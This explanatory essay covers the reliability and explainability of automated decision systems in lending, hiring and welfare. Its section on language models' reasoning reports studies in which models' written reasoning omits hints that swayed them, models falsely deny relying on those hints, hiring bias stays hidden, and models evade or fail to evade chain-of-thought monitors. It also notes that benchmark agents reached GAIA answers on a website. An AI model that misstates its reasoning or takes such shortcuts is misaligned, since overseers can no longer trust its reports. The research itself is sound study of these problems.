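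The score is easier to interpret when converted to the share of pairs of runs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. With five runs, that share is 0.625 × (1 − score). For a task with four successes, this gives 0.4, since four of the ten possible pairs include the failed run.

According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the models' outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. This means that 10% to 26% of pairs of attempts at the same question ended differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the questions and scored 0.60 for consistency, so about a quarter of its pairs of attempts ended differently.

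An agent can score high while failing most of its tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solved only 12.9% of the GAIA questions but scored 0.84, as high as any other model, because it mostly failed the same questions every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit even when the result is correct.

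For the airline tasks, the tracker has separate pages on *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The table compares the three models. Its third and fourth rows are converted from the published scores.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
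| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs of runs that end differently | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Average gap between confidence and success rate | 67 points | 27 points | 11 points |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The confidence gap measures calibration. The researchers grouped tasks by the model's stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. If a model's average confidence on a group of tasks is 90% and it succeeds at 55% of them, the gap for that group is 35 points. Calibration has improved a great deal in recent models, and Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks.

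Discrimination measures how well a model's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. The score is how often the model stated higher confidence for a task it solved than for one it failed, and guessing would give about 0.5. An operator that wants to send doubtful cases to a human needs discrimination, because calibration alone doesn't identify those cases. An agent that states 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

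Discrimination, which measures how well a model's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.7% of GAIA questions with a discrimination score of 0.77. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 79.2% but scored only 0.57 on discrimination.

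Rewording affected some models much more than others. On GAIA, models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy, although most of them coped well with failing tools. Even a score of 100% doesn't show that rewording had no effect, because the metric compares totals. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, it still scores 100%. Priest likewise found that in complaint handling, overall rates hardly moved while individual complainants' outcomes changed.

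Outcome consistency has a similar limitation because it records only success or failure. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund on one run and pays the wrong amount on the next has failed both times, so it scores as perfectly consistent. The scores therefore tend to understate how much an agent's decisions vary.

### How much do these results establish?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. The GAIA results support this, as the researchers note that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors. The conclusion seems a little harsh for the airline tasks, where overall reliability rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5 within five months. The overall score also includes resistance to tool failures, which had little room to improve because it was already close to perfect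 in some of the oldest models.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one agent program on each. Another language model judged the safety violations, and its judgments may be unreliable. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. While preparing the final version, the researchers discovered that agents could access the answers to GAIA questions, in some cases by going directly to a website that hosted them. They blocked the routes they found.

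The models stated their confidence after finishing the task, when a refund had already gone out or a booking had already changed. An airline could use that figure to select cases for review, but it can't help a customer who wants to know beforehand whether the agent will treat her request correctly. None of the tasks involved loans, jobs or benefits. The study also doesn't cover models newer than May 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available but which the researchers had not yet evaluated.

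Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold once someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. A lender that builds an agent on GPT-5.5 therefore cannot rely on scores from an airline simulation. It has to run its own loan applications through its own system several times, and repeat the test after each change.

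### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same text. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever a model allowed it and still got different outcomes. (Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no such setting, so some of their variation may be ordinary randomness.)

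Much of the explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

The chips that run language models split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel. How they split a sum can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at that moment. Different splits can give slightly different results, and when two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can determine which one the model outputs. The rest of the text then depends on that token.

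Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the chips add numbers in a fixed order regardless of the server's load, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

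Describing Feynman as from Queens or from New York City makes no practical difference, but small differences in wording can matter when an agent takes many steps. A different word in an early search query may lead the agent to another document and eventually to another decision. Two identical applications could then receive different answers because one arrived when the server was busy. On the GAIA benchmark, agents also browse live websites, which may change between runs.

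A conventional credit model is much less exposed to this because it produces a single score, and rounding could change the decision only for an applicant almost exactly on the threshold. An operator that replaces such a model with an agent may therefore introduce variation that its applicants didn't face before. If the operator has access to the agent's underlying model, it can recover some repeatability by running that model on its own servers with a fixed order of addition. It can also save the first decision and return it whenever the same application comes in again, but that decision is still whichever one the agent happened to produce first.

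### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Even if an operator removes all of this variation, so that the same application always gets the same answer, that answer may still depend on arbitrary details of how the model was developed. In Creel and Hellman's example, Juan's and Alice's outcomes depended on which of two equally accurate models an employer used. The general name for this situation is predictive multiplicity. Developers may end up with a different but equally accurate model if they use another random starting point or leave out a few old records.

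Simple arithmetic shows how much room there is. When two models give opposite yes-or-no answers about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of people on whom they disagree therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two lending models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree about anything from 0% to 40% of applicants. For the two lenders described earlier, one wrong about all the self-employed and the other wrong at random, the expected figure is

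0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Nearly a third of applicants would get a different decision from the other lender, although both can advertise the same accuracy.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often models of similar accuracy disagree about which criminal defendants in Florida would be arrested again. They found the most accurate model of a simple type that adds up weighted facts about the defendant, then searched for rivals that were at most 1% less accurate. One rival gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of the defendants. For 44%, at least one rival disagreed with the best model.

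These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most. A lender that retrains in the ordinary way should expect fewer reversals. Rearrest is also hard to predict, and higher error rates leave more room for models to disagree. The 44% is still disturbing, because the prediction for almost half of these people depended on a choice among models that were nearly equal in accuracy. Those models were also simple enough for anyone to read, so legibility doesn't protect against multiplicity.

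Under the formal definition, multiplicity makes a system unpredictable to anyone who knows the data and the purpose but not which model the operator chose. Once the operator fixes and publishes the model, applicants can find out what it will decide. They can still object that another model would have served equally well, and Creel and Hellman and their critics disagreed about whether that wrongs anyone.

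An operator can find out which applicants' outcomes depend on the particular data sample used to train its model. Cooper, Lee, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models on random resamples of the same data and estimated, for each person, the chance that two of the models would agree. For some people the models split so evenly that the decision was effectively arbitrary. They propose combining the models' votes and declining to decide when agreement is too low. A lender could pass those applications to a loan officer, who could ask for documents that the models never received. Without new evidence, two loan officers might well disagree about the same applicants too.

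## What makes a decision system transparent?

A loan officer who takes over an application from the software needs to know how the software reached its estimate. The applicant or a regulator may want to know too. Secrecy, lack of skill or complexity may prevent them from finding out. Jenna Burrell distinguishes these three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks*.

In practice, one source of opacity can lead to another. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from the program's documentation that people could understand the model if its owner published it. But outsiders can often reconstruct a short formula from its results, so a company that earns its money from a secret formula has a reason to make it complicated.

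A complex system can also be opaque in different ways. LaCroix and Prince (2023), in *Deep Learning and Ethics*, describe three levels of transparency that Creel distinguished earlier. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. If an agent refused a refund because the server was busy, reading the code would not reveal the reason. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* separates the opacity of a network's training from the opacity of its later decisions. A lender might trace every step from an application to a score and still not know why training produced those steps.

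### What to disclose, and to whom

An operator can disclose many things about a decision system, and most of them are useful to only some of the people concerned.

| What the operator discloses | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| That software takes part in the decision | The applicant, who otherwise wouldn't know to ask about it |
| The system's purpose | The public, which may object to the aim itself, such as maximising profit per customer |
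| The data | An auditor looking for proxies, and an applicant checking her own record for mistakes |
| The rules, or the model itself | An expert with time to study them, or anybody if they are short |
| Error rates for different groups | A regulator or journalist looking for discrimination |
| The reasons for one decision | The applicant, and whoever hears her appeal |

An applicant can't tell from a 5% error rate whether the decision about her was wrong. Knowing why she was refused is little help to a regulator checking for discrimination, which usually shows only across many cases.

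Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, treat transparency as a relation between whoever gives information and whoever receives it, so publishing a document that its readers can't understand achieves little. Their nine principles, written mainly for engineers, cover three phases. During design, engineers should plan for transparency from the start, document the data and the processing, and work out who will need which information. Once the system is in use, the operator should explain what data it processes, by what criteria it decides and what could go wrong. The last phase concerns the organisation, which should let auditors test typical and unusual cases, have a qualified person and not just a chatbot answer questions, and report regularly on the system's use and accuracy.

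The principle about criteria is the most demanding because it requires the operator to justify its criteria as well as describe them. The operator has to explain why certain data are an acceptable basis for an inference, why the inference is acceptable for this purpose, and whether it is reliable. Earnest, the student-loan company, could have accurately described its use of college default rates without explaining any of this.

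Felzmann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework contains no technical tools and that openness doesn't guarantee accountability. Wikipedia publishes every edit, but someone who posts a falsehood may never have to answer for it. Felzmann and colleagues also accept that more accurate systems are becoming harder to interpret, so designers must trade accuracy against interpretability. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule.

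### Models that people can read

Her position is that in high-stakes decisions, operators should use models that people can read instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody can. One example comes from CORELS, a program that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set at 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate on that data as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

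Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake when entering the shorter list. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three entries, it is 3%. A judge who can read the rules can also see what they leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Readable models can take other forms, such as a points system. In one that she reproduces, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. A man released at 22 with two prior arrests and no other scoring factors gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. A man released at 45 with the same record gets 0 points, which corresponds to a 26.9% risk. The younger man can check the sum himself, see that his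 age added a point, and object to that.

### Explanations added afterwards

The alternative is to keep the complex model and explain its decisions with a separate method. LaCroix and Prince describe one called LIME. To explain why an applicant was refused, LIME generates many fictional applicants who resemble the real one and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the closest matches the most influence. The weights indicate which facts count for or against similar applicants, even if nobody has seen inside the model.

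Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be entirely correct, since a perfect copy would make the original model unnecessary. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows for whom. It may also get the right answers from the wrong facts. In American data, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a simple model that uses race can closely imitate one that never receives it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it inferred from its own simple model that COMPAS depended on race. (Even if she is right, COMPAS could still treat groups unequally through proxies.)

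LIME's weighted sum only has to be accurate near one applicant, but she doesn't know how far "near" extends, and she may be planning a large change. Added explanations seem more useful to developers looking for faults. Rudin concedes that one would have exposed the lung-scan system that had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Her critics' main reply is that readable models predict worse. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) reports that lenders turned from logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, to large collections of decision trees because the trees predicted better. If readable models do predict worse, a lender that insists on using one will refuse more people who would have repaid.

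Rudin limits her claim mostly to tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes and missed payments, and grants that neural networks have a large advantage with images. Her best evidence on lending is a 2018 competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Her team instead submitted a readable model, which won a prize, and she reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on the data. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine-learning models.

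Larger comparisons mostly concern additive models, which give each fact its own curve. A person can look up how many points an income of 35,000 contributes, and then add up the points. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose performance where many facts interact. For example, heavy debt might be dangerous only for tenants with irregular incomes, and no sum of separate curves can express that. In tests, *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network built to be readable, matched opaque models on some datasets and came slightly behind collections of trees on another. It beat older readable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that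 the simplest readable models do lose some performance.

The successful models may also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models with curves for pairs of facts often learn shapes too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with her knowledge of the subject. A version restricted to simple bell-shaped surfaces was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets, and came close to models with unrestricted pairs.

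A lender can't easily tell in advance which readable method will suit its data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen of these methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Some methods were reliably better at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, they found no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did little to show which method would work best. The methods that searched for the smallest models also took much longer to train.

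Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. But those models can give different results for the same applicant, so a lender that switches to the simple one may keep its accuracy and still refuse different people.

Readable models generally seem to be only slightly less accurate than opaque ones on ordinary credit data, and sometimes equally accurate, but the difference varies too much for anyone to assume either. Rudin makes two proposals for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid an opaque model wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. The other would only require operators of opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The second proposal fits the evidence better because it would make operators measure the difference on their own task.

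Some lenders would object to readable models even if the models were just as accurate, because applicants could game them. Rudin answers that applicants can raise a well-designed score only by becoming better borrowers. This is true of a score based on missed payments, but not of every fact that helps predict default. If people who apply at three in the morning default more often, the lender can rely on that fact only until applicants learn about it and apply at another time.

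### The smallest change that flips the outcome

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of the imperfect copy. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have got it with £45,000. The operator can check this by running the model on the altered application, and the applicant doesn't need to know how the model works. Ideally, the altered application differs as little as possible from the real one.

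Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant with an income of 35 and two missed payments scores 70 − 20 = 50, so the lender refuses her. With an income of 40 she would have scored 80 − 20 = 60. With one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 70 − 10 = 60. Either change would have been enough, and the lender can truthfully give her either explanation.

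To decide which change is smaller, the usual method divides each one by how much that fact typically varies in the training data, because thousands and missed payments have no common unit. If incomes typically differ from the median by 10 thousand and missed payments by 1, the change in income counts as 5/10 = 0.5 and the change in payments as 1, so the lender tells the applicant about her income. At a second lender with the same rule, customers' incomes might typically differ from the median by only 4 thousand. The change in income then counts as 5/4 = 1.25, so that lender tells her about the missed payment. The applicant and the rule are the same, and neither calculation considers what she could actually do. She might get a raise within a month, but she can't undo a missed payment and may have to wait years for it to drop off her record.

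Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that operators gain a new form of power when they choose which explanation to give. A lender could, for instance, tell an applicant how to qualify for the interest rate that is most profitable for the lender, without mentioning how to get a lower one. But to choose the explanation that serves the applicant best, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, which she may not want to share.

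American credit law instead requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. One method in the official guidance is to compare the applicant with people who only just qualified and find the factors on which her score is furthest below theirs. If those people have an average income of 36 and one missed payment, they get 72 points for income and lose 10 for missed payments. The applicant is 2 points behind them on income and 10 behind on payments, so the principal reason is her missed payments, even though the first lender's counterfactual explanation was about income. Barocas and colleagues see the principal reason as closer to a justification and the counterfactual as closer to advice.

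A lender can correctly tell an applicant what would have changed its decision without revealing a bad reason for it. Suppose the rule also deducted ten points from residents of the applicant's district. Her score would be 40, and the lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 45 would have been enough. She would not learn about the deduction, and would probably conclude that she had been refused for earning too little.

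The advice also assumes that everything else stays the same. If she raises her income to 40 but misses another payment, she is back at 50. In a model that considers length of employment, changing jobs for a higher salary could hurt her application as much as the higher salary helps it. And the lender may have retrained the model by the time she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues report a suggestion by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat the explanation as a promise, which the lender must keep whatever its newer model recommends.

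Giving her several explanations would leave more of the choice to her, but there can be a great many. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but don't always exist, from sufficient ones, which always exist but can be many. In her case, changing either her income or her payment record would be enough, so neither change is necessary, while every income of 40 or more is sufficient.

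Each additional counterfactual explanation reveals more of the model. If a lender tells an applicant that the minimum income is 40 with two missed payments and 35 with one, anyone who guesses that the rule is a weighted sum of income and missed payments can work out that the minimum is 30 plus 5 for each missed payment. Lenders like these explanations partly because they keep the model secret, but a really helpful set of them might reveal it.

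### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, but it produces this text in the same way as any other output, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the process that led to the answer. An operator who files it as the explanation of a decision may therefore be recording a wrong one. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), on the blog Crooked Timber, makes this point about Claude Opus 4.8 and adds that organisations that build such models into their administration will lose steps that people could once examine.

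Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, asked models directly about unusual content in the question. The models answered that they had not relied on the hints, even when the instructions allowed them to and a comparison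 of their answers with and without the hints showed that they had.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports an experiment on hiring decisions by language models. When realistic details about the employer were added, the rates at which models recommended interviews differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer a candidate's race from the college on a CV, and their written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

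Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated earlier experiments with tasks hard enough that the model had to work through them in writing, and the relevant steps then appeared in the text. Refusing a loan seldom takes much calculation, so a lender is likely to get less trustworthy reasoning. Newer models also show less of their reasoning than older ones.

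An operator can get better evidence from a counterfactual test, which involves changing one fact in an application and running the model again. Because a language model's outputs vary from run to run, the operator would need to run each version several times before attributing a difference to that fact.

### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside the network instead of its text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an easier-to-interpret substitute, whose units often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these units affect one another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered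 "Sacramento".

They also found that the model described its own computation incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one path and computed the last digit along another. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even short prompts took hours of work, and a loan file is much longer. The substitute is also an approximation, so Rudin's objection to added explanations applies to it too. The Texas test partly answers that objection, because the researchers made the swap in the original model and saw the predicted effect.

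Checking whether one particular characteristic influenced a decision is easier than explaining the whole decision. In models whose weights are public, Karvonen and Marks found patterns associated with race and gender and neutralised them, which reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5%. An auditor could use the same approach to check for a characteristic she already suspects, but not to list everything that influenced a refusal. She would also need access to the model's internals. A lender that rents its model over the internet receives only text. The supplier could examine the internals but usually doesn't have the repayment records that would show which decisions were mistakes.

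## Are people owed an explanation, and does it help them?

A full explanation of a neural network's decision can take researchers hours and still leave much out. Simpler explanations take less effort, but the operator must still do some work to provide them, and they may reveal part of its model. Whether the law should require them depends on whether operators owe them to anyone and on what people can do with them. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to an explanation, although European law already contains a legal right to one.

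### Vredenburgh's argument

Washington, D.C. used a model called IMPACT to score its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. A private company had built the model, which was complicated and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

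She borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on the discretion of people with power. To count as a right, the limit has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must do so better than the alternatives, and it must not cost anyone so much that they could reasonably reject it. Her argument has five premises:

1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means representing their own interests to decision-makers and finding their way through the rules.
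2. This interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't avoid.
3. Opacity threatens it.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
5. Explanations come at a tolerable cost.

Self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, adapting one's conduct to them, and getting mistakes corrected. These abilities support one another. For example, a sensible person wouldn't spend three years qualifying for a post if she could be disqualified by a clerical error that she couldn't get fixed.

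Vredenburgh thinks people can't simply leave a court, or a private institution that controls goods they can hardly do without, the way they could leave a chess club whose rules they dislike. The people at the top of such institutions set rules for others without knowing much about their lives, so the rules may be unfair because of ignorance as well as malice. Like Fuller, she thinks a government may punish people only if they had a chance to learn the rule and obey it. She adds that a competition is unfair if only some of the competitors know what it takes to win.

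The fourth premise is harder to defend, because evidence that something went wrong might be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All of them used personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. He never got an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, had enough evidence to file a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency, even though there was little of it.

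Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She can't object until she knows the employer's reasons. This is true, but the example seems to show that the other applicants lack a lawyer, and a lawyer can achieve a lot with evidence alone. Under American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh herself describes, an employer has to justify its method only once someone has found a suspicious statistical pattern in its hiring.

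The explanations she has in mind describe rules and leave out most of the calculation. They should include the main reasons for a rule, so that people can dispute them. They should also cover what generally leads to the result the rule rewards, so that people can change what they do. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refuses people whose debts exceed 35% of their income because they default more often, and that borrowers who keep some savings are much less likely to miss a payment.

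Operators could object that such explanations are either too general to be useful or too expensive to tailor to each person. Vredenburgh answers that a general description is enough if people who can't use it get free expert help. Welfare claimants in Indiana had something like this before the state automated the process. A claimant refused for "failure to cooperate" could call her caseworker and find out which signature was missing.

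Sometimes a general description of how a system works is all people need. An Australian government system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The system credits her with 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and so calculates that she claimed too much. Anyone who knows the method can spot this mistake in their own case. After campaigners publicised the method, people used the information to correct their debts.

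That system followed a simple rule. For a neural network, Vredenburgh would let the operator explain decisions with a simpler model that imitates the real one. Rudin objects to this practice because the copy is sometimes wrong. Vredenburgh sees the danger and makes the requirement depend on the stakes. If a decision imposes a serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the operator may not use a system whose rules those people have no opportunity to learn. If it distributes benefits, rougher explanations are acceptable as long as applicants are equally well placed to use them. She also thinks people need less detail when lenders use many different models, presumably because a refusal under one set of criteria then rules out fewer other options.

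### Trust and due consideration

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from consent. Someone who signs up to a service lets the company use her data based on what it tells her it will do with them. A company that uses machine learning often can't tell her everything at that point, because it will find new uses for the data and its model will change. Her consent is therefore incomplete without some assurance that she can trust the company. They argue that a company's willingness to explain itself afterwards helps to provide that assurance in a way nothing else can.

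They describe two occasions for an explanation. A "remedial" explanation is for someone whom a decision has harmed or wronged. Their example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019 and got a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said that it didn't base decisions on gender, but this statement about applicants in general didn't tell Hansson why the system had treated her as it did. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

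An "updating" explanation is for someone who has not been harmed and wants to know whether to keep trusting the company. For example, a student who has used a job-search site for a year reads that such sites can discriminate, and asks what this one has done with her data since she accepted its terms.

An independent auditor, or a regulator that can impose large fines, could probably provide the assurance too. Either might give customers better grounds for trust than a letter from the company, since a customer who can't check the letter has to trust the company to have written it honestly. Kim and Routledge also accept that the right loses much of its basis wherever an operator doesn't need consent. Their argument therefore does little to show that a welfare claimant is owed an explanation when an agency processes her data under a statute, which is the kind of case where Vredenburgh's argument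 is strongest.

Explaining a decision may also fall short of what the decision-maker owes. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, imagine a judge who tosses a coin to decide whether to grant bail and tells the defendant so. The defendant has a complete and accurate explanation, but the judge has still wronged him. In their view she owed him "due consideration", a way of deciding that responds properly to the moral claims he has on her. This duty covers both how she gathers and weighs evidence about him and how she treats him in light of it.

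Operators who don't know what rules their system applies can't tell whether they are giving people due consideration. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending rates everybody named Aloysius as extremely dangerous, whatever else is in their file. The name is so rare that a general description of the model would leave this rule out. Grant and colleagues think a court would still have a reason not to use the model, so they ask for more detailed knowledge than Vredenburgh does.

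This duty falls on the operator whether or not applicants ask questions, so it is a firmer basis for requiring lenders to understand their own software. Earnest's employees, who had to explain refusals without seeing how the model worked, would have failed this duty even if no applicant had read the refusal letter. However, a bank could fully meet this duty without telling its applicants anything.

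### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those with power must justify its use in terms everyone could accept), and a right to have a whole system explained. They conclude that each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people need.

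For example, if a benefits office has the wrong income on file for someone, a right to see and correct their file would let them fix the mistake without knowing how the model works. If a lender's model discriminates, an audit of several thousand decisions is much more likely to reveal it than a letter explaining the decision to one applicant.

Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. That seems too quick. Many legal protections matter in only a small share of cases, but people have them in every case because nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be. If an agency refuses 500,000 claims a year, and only an explanation would expose the mistake in one refusal out of 200, that is 2,500 people a year. Whether that justifies 500,000 explanations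 depends largely on what each one costs. An explanation costs almost nothing when the system uses a short list of rules, but it may be prohibitively expensive for a neural network, and then Karlan and Kugelberg have a much better case.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that a general right to detailed explanations would make decisions worse. They argue that an explanation must track the truth and be open to independent checking to serve self-advocacy. In "open-ended" settings, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good decision and can't set them in advance, they argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy. They apply this argument to human decisions and find a similar conflict in AI systems.

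Hiring a cook shows how this might happen. A restaurant owner who promises the job to the applicant with the most years of experience can give everyone she rejects an explanation they can check. But during the trial shifts, she may discover that staying calm when three orders go wrong at once is what matters. She hadn't considered this before, and she can't easily prove it to an applicant who lost his temper. She can stick to years of experience and perhaps hire a worse cook, or follow her judgement and give reasons that he must take on trust.

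Consumer lending is less open-ended than this, because a lender knows it is looking for repayment. Readable models also seem to predict repayment nearly as well as opaque ones, so the conflict in lending is probably small. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that legality, fairness or trust sometimes requires operators to give detailed explanations. A welfare claimant could still demand one because the agency has to follow its statute. Their argument is mainly a problem for extending Vredenburgh's right to explanation to cover appointments, admissions and similar decisions.

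### Do machines face a higher standard?

Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies elsewhere. This objection doesn't really apply to Vredenburgh. She intends her argument to cover any opaque bureaucracy, and her opening example is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge. She also points out that people are already legally required to give reasons in many settings. For instance, British employers must give particular reasons for a dismissal if the employee requests them.

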